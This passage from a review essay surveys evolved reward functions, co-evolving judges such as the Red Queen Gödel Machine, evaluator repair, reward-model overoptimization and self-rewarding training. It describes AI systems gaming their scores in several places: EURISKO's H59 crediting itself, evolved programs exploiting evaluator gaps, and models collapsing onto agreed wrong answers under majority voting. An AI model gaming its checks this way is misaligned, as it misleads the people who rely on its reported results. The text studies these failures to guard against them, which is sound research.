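which is 1 for one maze, a quarter for two and 1 in 256 for five. But more mazes help only if they differ in the right way. A thousand mazes with food in the east would be no better than one. Chalmers's and DeepMind's learning rules both generalised better after practice on more tasks.

A reward can fit one learner just as closely. *Evolving A Sense Of Valency* (Damoulas, 2004) used evolution to find what an agent should treat as good or bad, which psychologists call valence. The agent had one or two internal drives, such as energy, each with ten levels. Its actions raised or lowered a drive by one level or left it unchanged, and its fitness depended on reaching the top level quickly and staying there. The evolved reward depended strongly on $\gamma$, the number that sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. A larger reward near the top was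 enough when $\gamma$ was high, but when it was low, the reward had to guide the agent at every level.

A reward nine steps away keeps 39% of its value when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, but only about 0.00005% when $\gamma$ is 0.2. A reward function that evolved with a high-$\gamma$ learner may therefore give a low-$\gamma$ learner almost no guidance, even on the same task.

### Evolved valences in a changing world

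In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues compared three versions of this agent. The first inherited a table of rewards for moving between levels, and the second inherited a small neural network that produced such rewards. Both learned what to do by Q-learning. The third inherited the value of every action directly and learned nothing during its life.

In a stable world with one drive, all three versions produced perfect agents. With two drives and a fitness function that required the best action every time, direct evolution had not produced a perfect agent after 50,000 generations.

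The researchers then reversed the effects of the actions, so that whatever had raised a drive now lowered it. Even when this happened in every generation, both versions with evolved rewards kept producing perfect agents after some early fluctuations. The version with inherited action values never stabilized, and even when the reversals came only every 600 generations, its fitness collapsed each time.

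The evolved rewards kept working after each reversal because they referred to the agent's internal state. High energy was still good, and each new agent could learn the new way to get it. This is good evidence for evolving the rewards and leaving the rest to learning, as long as the goal stays the same. If low energy had become the healthy state, the rewards would have been wrong too.

The experiment is much weaker as evidence that evolution finds better rewards than people do, because it had no hand-written reward for comparison. One successful network gave −1 for every move except staying at the top level, which earned +1, and a person could have written that rule in one line. Agents could also practise for at least 10,000 cycles without losing fitness, so their fitness didn't reflect the time they spent learning. Damoulas points out that evolving the reward shifts the design work to the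 fitness function, which a person still has to write.

An evolved reward may also have no stable target. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) observes that when agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on how the others behave. The best reward then changes as the others change, so a reward that scored well against earlier competitors may do poorly against later ones.

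### Evidence that would count

The Huxley-Gödel Machine has had one of the more informative tests. In a larger search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it improved an agent that uses the model GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the agent on 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that had played no part in the search:

| Agent, using GPT-5 mini | Unseen tasks solved |
|---|---|
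| Original agent | 72 (34.8%) |
| SWE-agent, designed by people | 82 (39.6%) |
| Evolved agent | 83 (40.1%) |

About two thirds of the gain carried over, which is encouraging, but the evolved agent is only one task ahead of the human design. Even its lead of 11 tasks over the original agent is uncertain, because if the two agents' results were independent, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

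They also switched the agent to GPT-5, a stronger model, and it solved 48.8% of the unseen tasks, compared with 48.3% for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Since the two agents used different models, this comparison can't show whether the evolved changes still helped. Running the original agent on GPT-5 as well would show that.

A convincing test would freeze the evolved reward, rule or agent, then change the length of the run, the kind of task and the learner one at a time. Changing them all at once makes a failure hard to explain, and a success could come entirely from a better model. At each stage, researchers should compare the evolved version with the version the search started from and with a human design tuned using the same amount of computation. They would also have to repeat the whole outer search several times, because testing one evolved reward on a thousand tasks can show that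 it is good, but not that the search reliably finds good ones.

Detecting small gains also requires many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 40% to 45%, each agent would have to attempt about 1,500 tasks, assuming the results are independent. Giving both agents the same tasks and comparing them task by task can reduce that number, especially if they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones.

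## Can the judge evolve along with what it judges?

Lenat (1983) described EURISKO, one of the first programs that could rewrite the rules guiding its own search. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for new ideas in fields such as set theory, chip design and war games. It stored heuristics in the same form as the ideas they produced, so one heuristic could modify another or create a new one. Each heuristic and idea had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with its results. In a game about fleets of spaceships, for example, the worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because ships that carried them kept losing.

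H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, soon reached a worth of 999, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. H59 had been adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth. Heuristics could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard that Lenat added, so he finally set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

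Lenat's own judgement was also part of the system. EURISKO ran overnight, and each morning Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones that made sense. The program's fleet won a national tournament in 1981, and Lenat gave about 60% of the credit to himself and 40% to EURISKO. The win therefore doesn't show what the worth scores would have achieved without his daily corrections.

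### Co-evolution with nothing to hack

H59 depended on access to the program's records. Co-evolution, in which candidates change together with whatever judges or opposes them, can go wrong even without such access, though it can also work very well.

In 1990 Daniel Hillis used evolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Hillis wanted to sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. Evolution with ordinary tests got stuck at 65 comparisons, so he let the tests evolve too. Each test, or "parasite," was a small set of inputs, and it did well when the networks it met failed to sort them. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best human design.

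Hillis's parasites could change which inputs a network was tested on, but not what counted as sorted, so the tests could become harder without becoming wrong. Anyone can also check a finished network completely by trying all 65,536 strings of sixteen 0s and 1s, since a network that sorts every one of these will sort any sixteen numbers.

In 2001, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied co-evolution without such a standard, using simple games about numbers. The researchers could measure how good each player was, but selection depended only on who won. In the simplest game, a player is a string of bits, its value is the number of 1s, and the higher value wins.

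Suppose two populations of 100-bit strings play against each other, and the string with more 1s wins. Strings in the first population have between 60 and 65 1s, while those in the second have between 40 and 45. The first population wins every game, so all the scores within each population are equal. Selection then can't favour any string over the others in its population, just as it can't when a fitness function rewards everything. Mutation pulls the stronger population down towards 50 1s, the average for random strings, until the two populations overlap and useful competition resumes.

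A decline is harder to notice when two populations are well matched. Each wins half its games whether they have about 20 ones each or about 90, so both can get worse together without any change in their results.

Cycling requires a slightly richer game. Let each player have two numbers, and let a contest depend only on the number where the two players are closest:

| Champion | Challenger | Closest on | Winner |
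|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | (1, 6) | Second number | (1, 6) |
| (1, 6) | (2, 4) | First number | (2, 4) |
| (2, 4) | (4, 5) | Second number | (4, 5) |

Each of the first two rounds produces a new champion that beats the one before, yet the second new champion, (2, 4), is worse than the original, (4, 5), on both numbers. The third round brings the original back, and the cycle can start again.

Lenat had seen such circles among EURISKO's fleets. When A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the program kept the candidates involved but lowered their worth, and then tried a very different fleet. It also tested new fleets against a few earlier ones. In the number game, a rematch between (2, 4) and (4, 5) would have exposed the decline. But an archive of old opponents helps only if it includes opponents that can reveal such a decline.

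### Why a fixed judge wears out

An evaluator that never changes can't cycle or drift, but a search can exploit it. In the fleet game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to remove designs like these, but EURISKO won again with a different fleet that exploited the new rules.

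Similar things happened in program-evolution studies in 2026. In one of them, *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues evolved programs that decide which parts of a long prompt a language model can drop from its working memory. The evaluator measured how well the model still answered questions. One mutation deleted the code that limited how much to keep, so the program kept everything and received an artificially high score. Poudel and colleagues then made the evaluator check the form and size of each program's output before scoring it. A program that fails this check now counts as invalid, however well the model answers.

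AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, can't modify the function that scores its candidates. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors et al., 2026) reports that candidates sometimes get a high score by returning an unexpected type of data. The scheduling program that left out nearly all its transactions exploited a similar gap. None of these programs could edit its evaluator, so a protected core like Lenat's would not have stopped them.

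With AlphaEvolve, the judge in effect evolves between runs, and people choose the changes. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments and describe a cycle in which users inspect the results, work out what they should have asked for, and revise the problem or its scoring before the next run. The system also has an agent that scans new set-ups for known tricks.

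A fixed judge can also stop telling candidates apart even when none of them tricks it. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved agents that write scientific papers, with a language model as the reviewer. When they kept the same reviewer throughout, it eventually accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so its verdicts could no longer be used to select better writers.

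These cases support letting the evaluator change, and doing so automatically if the search is too fast for people to keep up. The number games support the opposing view that an evaluator free to change can get worse without its scores showing it, and that every change therefore has to be tested against an anchor the search cannot alter. Iacob and colleagues accept both arguments, and their system is the most careful attempt so far to combine them.

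### Changing the judge at set times

The Red Queen Gödel Machine takes its name from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. It extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to build on by how well their descendants perform. In the new system, each candidate is a folder of code containing an agent that does a task, an evaluator that judges that kind of work, and another agent that rewrites the folder.

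The search proceeds in epochs. During each one, a single frozen evaluator judges all the work that needs a judge, so every agent faces the same standard. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on the anchor, which is a set of real accept and reject decisions for paper reviewers, human grades for proof graders, and, for code reviewers on one benchmark, code changes known to pass or fail their tests. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it has a higher anchor score. Its ratings of the current agents' work don't count, so a reviewer can't get chosen by approving everything they produce.

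The anchor score is deliberately cautious. If an evaluator has judged $S$ cases correctly and $F$ incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+F)$$

which describes how good the evaluator might plausibly be. One that gets 8 of 10 cases right scores about 0.53, while one that gets 70 of 100 right scores about 0.62. The evaluator with the longer record wins despite its lower success rate, which protects the search from judges that were merely lucky.

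Replacing the judge makes its old verdicts misleading. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted nine of agent A's ten papers, and its stricter successor accepts six of agent B's ten. The counts would favour A, although B may be the better writer. The system therefore labels every result with the evaluators that influenced it, and when it replaces a judge, it erases the results that depended on that judge. It keeps the papers, and the new judge scores them only if the search returns to the agent that wrote them. Results that didn't involve the judge, such as those from running tests on code, also stay.

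Frequent erasure would add a lot of work, so the main searches allow replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations. Even if every earlier result had to be scored again at each replacement, the extra work would be at most twice the search's budget.

Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a replacement can lose. Let $Q(e)$ be the score that evaluator $e$ would get on the anchor with unlimited testing, and let $\hat{Q}(e)$ be the system's estimate of it. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the truth, and the new evaluator has the highest estimate, then

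$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(e_{\text{new}}) - \eta \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(e_{\text{old}}) - \eta \;\ge\; Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

Measurement error may overrate the new judge by up to $\eta$ and underrate the old one by up to $\eta$, so a replacement can lower the anchor score by at most $2\eta$. If the judges are deterministic and each one evaluates every case, $\eta$ is zero and every replacement raises the score.

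With realistic amounts of testing, the guarantee is weak. If an evaluator's true score is 0.70 and it gets 70 of 100 cases right, its cautious estimate of 0.62 is off by 0.08, so the bound would allow a loss of 16 points. The actual loss should usually be much smaller, because the caution lowers the estimates for both judges. But small losses can add up over several replacements, and the bound covers only the anchor. An evaluator can keep its score there and still get worse at judging the work the agents now produce.

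### How much the changing judge contributed

The main result comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine that kept its evaluators fixed. Both used GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort during the search. In the Red Queen search, an evolving code reviewer, as well as the benchmark's own tests, judged every solution. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved at each level of effort.

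| Coder | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a standard set-up | 68.8 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| Search with fixed evaluators | 75.0 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

There were only 28 held-out tasks, so the scores of 82.1% and 75.0% mean that one coder solved 23 tasks and the other solved 21. If the results were independent, two equally good coders would show a gap at least this large in the same direction about three times in ten. Iacob and colleagues also ran each search only once. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, the Red Queen coder solved 119 of 166 held-out tasks and the coder from the fixed search solved 116, though the Red Queen search used fewer tokens.

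In the DeepSWE run, the system replaced its reviewer 11 times, but only three times before it created the winning coder. Every reviewer before the last one accepted nearly all the solutions it saw, including at least 80% of those that failed their tests, so these verdicts can hardly have guided the search. The last reviewer did distinguish good solutions from bad ones, but it was introduced after the winning coder already existed.

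Working on two related roles may still have helped the coder, even if the reviewer was a poor judge. Of the code changes the system accepted, 83% affected parts that the coder and the reviewer shared, or both roles at once. An improvement made for the reviewer, such as a better way of reading a task, could therefore also help the coder.

Another experiment changed the tasks instead of the judge. Agents wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, and during the search a fixed formula scored how well the robot walked after training on each one. In the Red Queen version, obstacles appeared in the robot's path after the first epoch and later became wider. Iacob and colleagues then asked the best agent from each search to write rewards for jumping, a task the searches had not included.

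| Search | Average jump score | Standard deviation | Searches that produced a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same walking task throughout | 0.306 | 0.128 | 3 of 5 |
| Walking with added obstacles | 0.365 | 0.053 | 5 of 5 |

The score is the greatest height of the robot's body in metres. Each average covers 30 trials, six from each of five searches. If the 30 trials per version were independent, the difference of 0.059 would be about 2.3 times its standard error. If trials from the same search tend to be similar, the evidence is weaker, and if they were identical, the difference would be about equal to its standard error. The result suggests that more varied practice makes the search more reliable, but the experiment did not test evolved judges.

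Writing is a better test of the idea, since no program can check whether a paper is good. No human expert read the papers, but a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of those by the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed search. One of the four reviewers had evolved in the Red Queen run, but the gain was similar without it, as the other three accepted 43.7% and 25.7% on average. However, the Red Queen search had used about five times as many tokens as the fixed search by the time it found its best writer. A Red Queen writer found with about as many tokens as the fixed search used had an acceptance rate of 38.8%, so most of the gain came early.

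For olympiad proofs, the choice of graders made more difference. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, and a system designed by people averaged 4.07. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, the prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system scored 4.08. The prover still beat the one from the fixed search, which scored 3.60. An evolved judge shouldn't help grade the agents that evolved under it, since they may have adapted to its particular preferences.

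### Repairing an evaluator during the search

A search can repair its evaluator, rather than replace it, whenever an outside check exposes a mistake. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes HASE, a system in which a single language model writes solutions and can also edit the program that scores them. A second evaluator, which the model can't edit, checks selected solutions at intervals. If the two evaluators disagree, HASE adds the case to a list of known mistakes. It accepts an edit to the scoring program only if the edit corrects more of these mistakes without breaking anything that already worked.

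Luo and colleagues tested HASE on packing circles into a square and gave it a scoring program that checked whether the radii were valid numbers, but not whether the circles overlapped or stuck out of the square. The model soon reached a score of 35.46, more than 13 times what the best legal packing achieves, but the outside evaluator gave the same solution zero. HASE added the missing checks.

The new overlap check allowed an error of $10^{-8}$, although the task permitted only $10^{-12}$. This made no difference until the model found packings that met the looser limit but failed the stricter one. After HASE made a second repair, the search matched the best known score, 2.635983. A similar experiment, which placed points in a triangle, needed one repair because the first scoring program accepted points outside the triangle.

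These experiments show that a model can repair its own evaluator when something else reveals the mistakes, but not that it would have noticed them by itself. Between the two repairs, the scoring program agreed with every known case but was still wrong. The outside evaluator was also a correct program for the same task, so the search could have used it from the start. Repair is more useful when the outside check is slow or scarce, like an entry to a competition.

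*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a much less informative check. One language model writes a skill, a package of instructions and scripts for a professional task, and another writes tests for the results. While the skill fails any of these tests, the tests stay fixed and the first model revises the skill. When the skill passes them all, the benchmark's hidden tests return only pass or fail. If it fails, the second model has to write harder tests without knowing what went wrong.

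With skills made this way, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.1% of 85 tasks, compared with 30.6% without skills and 53.5% with skills written by people. But the system could consult the hidden tests up to five times for each task and kept the version that did best on them, and the same tests determined the final score. The human-written skills weren't selected this way, so the comparison doesn't establish that evolved skills are better on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found that the evolved skills helped six other models, though on the same tasks.

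In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) went further and kept the benchmark's own checker out of the search. Their system reads a task, such as reorganising a set of folders, and creates examples of correct and incorrect outcomes. It then writes a program to tell them apart, freezes that program, and uses it to evolve the agent's way of working. With this method, the model GLM-5.2 correctly completed 18 of 30 file-management tasks, up from 6. They ran each search only once. They also didn't compare it with the same number of attempts without evolution, so repeated attempts may explain part of the gain.

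The homemade evaluators accepted the final result on 21 tasks, and three of those results were wrong. In one task, the agent had to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in each of eight empty folders, but the evaluator checked only five of them. VeriEvolve could repair all three evaluators by comparing the faulty result with a correct one from a stronger model. But it relied on the benchmark's checker both to identify the faulty results and to confirm that the stronger model's results were correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system still depends on an external verifier for these steps.

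### What an anchor leaves unchecked

An anchor shows how well an evaluator judges the cases in the anchor. Whether the evaluator judges the search's later products equally well depends on how closely they resemble those cases, and selection tends to make them differ.

VeriEvolve gives a rough measure of the difference. Its evaluators agreed with the external checker on all 141 outcomes that the system had created for testing them. If new outcomes came from the same source, that record would make an error rate above about 2% unlikely. On 122 outcomes that agents later produced, the evaluators made nine mistakes, a rate of 7.4%. They rejected six correct results and accepted three faulty ones. The false acceptances matter more because the search can stop at a faulty result and report success.

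The gap was wider for paper reviewers. The reviewer from the fixed search agreed with 88% of the human decisions on held-out papers, the best result of any reviewer Iacob and colleagues tested. Yet it accepted papers by AI systems between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as papers by people. The anchor contained only papers by people, so it couldn't show how the reviewer would treat papers by AI systems.

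To correct this, Iacob and colleagues gave each new reviewer extra credit for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. A quarter of the reviewer's score depended on these rejections, and the rest came from the anchor. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of papers from each source, while its agreement with human decisions fell to 80%. But nobody had established that the AI-written papers deserved rejection. Equal acceptance rates would be fair only if the two groups were equally good, and the anchor contains no information about whether they were.

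The DeepSWE run shows how this kind of credit can go wrong, because tests revealed which solutions were correct. One of the earlier reviewers judged 201 solutions, of which only 25 failed their tests. It accepted 92% of the solutions that passed and 92% of those that failed, so nearly nine in ten of the solutions it accepted were correct. Rewarding later reviewers for rejecting such solutions mostly rewards them for rejecting good work. This may be why the final reviewer accepted only 35% of the solutions that passed their tests and 21% of those that failed.

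An anchor can also become less reliable when a search uses it repeatedly. If the search compares dozens of evaluators on the same hundred cases, the winner will owe part of its score to luck. Iacob and colleagues kept separate cases for the final test, which reveals this overfitting but doesn't prevent it. New cases would help, especially if they came from the search's latest outputs, but something outside the search has to supply the right answers.

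A search can still reduce the number of answers it needs from an external verifier. Li and colleagues went back over their file-management tasks to see what would have happened if the system had flagged every accepted result that differed from the stronger model's. It would have flagged all three faulty results, but also 10 of the 18 correct ones, so a difference didn't prove a mistake. Flagging would still have worked fairly well for choosing what to check, because the verifier would have had to examine only 13 results instead of 21.

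## How reward models and self-generated training signals compare

Most of today's language models learn from training signals that were not evolved, but these signals fail in some of the same ways as evolved fitness functions. One common source is a reward model, which learns to predict what people prefer. The language model can also supply the signal itself by grading its own answers, checking how often they agree, or measuring its own confidence.

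### Learning a score from comparisons

To train a reward model, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A neural network then learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the answer people chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected, training minimises

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

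Here $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a predicted chance that people prefer the first answer. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance. The loss is then 0.31 if people prefer that answer and 1.31 if they prefer the other.

A reward model that gave every answer the same score would give each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, for a loss of 0.69. Any network that predicts people's choices even slightly better than chance has a lower loss, so the human choices rule out a function that rewards every answer equally.

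The language model then learns by reinforcement to produce answers with high scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the ways this goes wrong, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The language model is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of it from before this training. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the model's distribution of answers differs from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference.

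### When the score rises and quality falls

The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model's answers become less like these. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then trained a language model to score highly on a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

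The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the original model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero, the original model's score, at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$. Training about 2.7 times as far as the peak therefore wastes the whole gain. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. They fitted a similar formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what would happen with 60,000.

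Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Part of the gap between the two scores arises because selecting answers by a noisy score favors those that scored too high by chance. This noise alone would shrink the real gain, but the gold score would still rise. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the answers become less like its training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops improving the answers.

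Later work has mostly extended this picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found nearly the same curve in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes more recent results on possible remedies. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. Reward models that reason before they score do better on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks or reverses when a language model trains against them. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization (2026)* proposed a theory with separate budgets for the distance a model may move and for the preference data behind its reward. Earlier theories had usually taken the reward model as given.

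### A model that grades its own answers

Self-rewarding training uses the language model as its own judge instead of a separate one. The model writes several answers, grades each one when prompted, and is then trained to make the highly graded answers more likely. The updated model writes and grades the next batch, so the judge changes with every update even though nothing trains it to judge well.

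*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested self-grading on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. Two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, both improved. Around step 200 their grades became less accurate as the models began to exploit their own grading, but the accuracy then recovered and the true success rate kept rising. In a version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions, the success rate rose from above 60% to above 80%.

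The method was fragile even on this favourable task. Without the instruction training, the smaller model learned with one of two grading prompts and failed with the other. The survey reports that on broader tasks, URPO, which trains a model to answer and judge at the same time, often failed to develop a reliable judge from self-generated signals alone and also needed human preference data.

### Agreement among answers

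Majority voting rewards the answer a model gives most often, so no grader is needed. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. If 14 of the answers are "12", ten are "15" and the rest are scattered, each "12" earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, whether or not "12" is correct. The model trains on these rewards, then repeats the process on new problems.

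This works at first because agreement is a fairly good sign of correctness. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (2026)* sampled 64 answers per problem and found that the most frequent answers were mostly right, the rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were unreliable.

Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on three sets of problems. At its best, the model scored about twice as high on other competitions as before training. On two of the sets, training with voting did as well as training with the correct answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with about 17,000 problems, voting reached about 75% of the level achieved with correct answers. After 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, accuracy collapsed while the reward shot up, and the model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

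*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision? (2026)* gives an example of the same collapse. A model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed. This is much like the function that scores everything 1, except that the model has to change its behaviour first.

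Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. The first was to stop training when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers, which reintroduces an outside check. The second was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. The third was to use votes that the original model had cast before training. Because these frozen votes differ between problems, giving the same answer to every problem no longer brings a high reward. *Co-rewarding (2025)* compared votes on each problem with votes on a rephrased version and stayed stable on three models for which ordinary voting declined sharply.

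In experiments by He and colleagues, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable combination of settings. The number of problems mattered more. Training stayed stable for all 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. A model can satisfy a small set by settling on an answer to each problem, after which the votes provide no further training signal.

### Why wrong votes can still help

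On a single problem, training on majority votes can only reinforce the answer the model already gives most often. Suppose 40% of its answers are the same wrong answer and 30% are correct. If each update doubles the odds of the most common answer, its share grows to 57%, 73% and then 84% over three updates, while the correct answer's share falls to 8%. Yet models trained on their own votes also begin to solve problems they used to get wrong.

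Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at many problems together. Each problem pushes the model's weights in some direction, and an update sums these pushes. In their measurements, a problem's own push accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the errors from 100 problems point in unrelated directions, they add up to only about ten times a single error, while a component that all the problems share adds up to 100 times its size in one problem.

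To test this, Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the expected update from each reward agreed with the update from correct labels. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
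| Correct labels, some flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Model's own confidence | not applicable | 0.902 |

The second and third rows contain the same number of errors, but only the errors that follow a common rule mislead the model. Some of a reward model's errors are of this kind, because a bias toward long or confident answers affects its scores on every prompt.

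On difficult problems kept out of training, voting corrected 13 of the 66 wrong majority answers, about three times as many as resampling alone would have changed. On a standard set of 500 problems, votes raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while correct labels raised it to 84.5%.

These runs lasted only about 20 steps, so they don't contradict the later collapses. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement (2026)* traces collapse to a direction that problems share. Removing that direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Larger training sets made the problem worse, which fits He and colleagues' results.

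The evidence on frozen votes is less consistent. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen votes were nearly as accurate as current votes but pushed the model much less in the right direction. Shafayat and colleagues found that frozen votes trained a model about as well as current ones. But their result is weak evidence that frozen votes are just as good, because the model they used improves with almost any reward, as the random-reward experiments below show.

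### Confidence as a reward

A model can also learn from its confidence in a single answer, without voting. As it writes, it gives a probability to every possible next token, and a confidence reward is higher when these probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. One version multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, and others average a measure of certainty across those tokens.

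He and colleagues got a surprising gain from an averaged version. They trained a model on one problem at a time, choosing six problems whose most confident answer was usually wrong. The model still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. However, these were the two problems that the same kind of training had already corrected when applied to them directly. The experiment shows that such transfer can happen but doesn't measure how often.

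In longer runs on DAPO, each formula failed in a different way. Multiplying probabilities gives shorter answers higher scores. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of ten tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. As a result, the model's answers became too short. Averaging removes this penalty, but the model raised its average by repeating text that it found easy to predict. Self-certainty, which measures how far the probabilities are from being equal for all tokens, declined more slowly, at about the same pace as voting.

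### Training on coin tosses

An improvement after training with a self-generated reward doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some deliberately useless, and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain (percentage points) |
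|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Majority voting worked nearly as well as correct answers, but it beat rewards assigned by coin toss by only 5.7 points. The useless rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes harmed them. They also helped Qwen much less on a 2025 competition, whose problems were newer than the model's training data.

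Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were useless. But this increase can explain only part of the gain in accuracy. If the two success rates stayed the same and every answer used code, accuracy would rise by 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

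*Checking the Checkers (2026)* lists three competing explanations for the effect of random rewards:

- **Clipping.** The training method limits how much a token's probability can change, relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that this favours habits the model already has, such as writing code.
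- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization? (2025)* therefore trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement.
- **The strength of the model.** On this view, clipping is too weak to teach anything, and strong models from other families can benefit too. *Exploration vs Exploitation (2025)* argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

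*Probe with Participation Trophies (2026)* adds that the prompt matters. It used random rewards to train an OLMo model on meaningless strings of tokens. The model's scores stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the strings appeared alone, but were very different when an instruction to solve a maths problem came first. The instruction may call up a skill the model already has, which some random updates then happen to strengthen.

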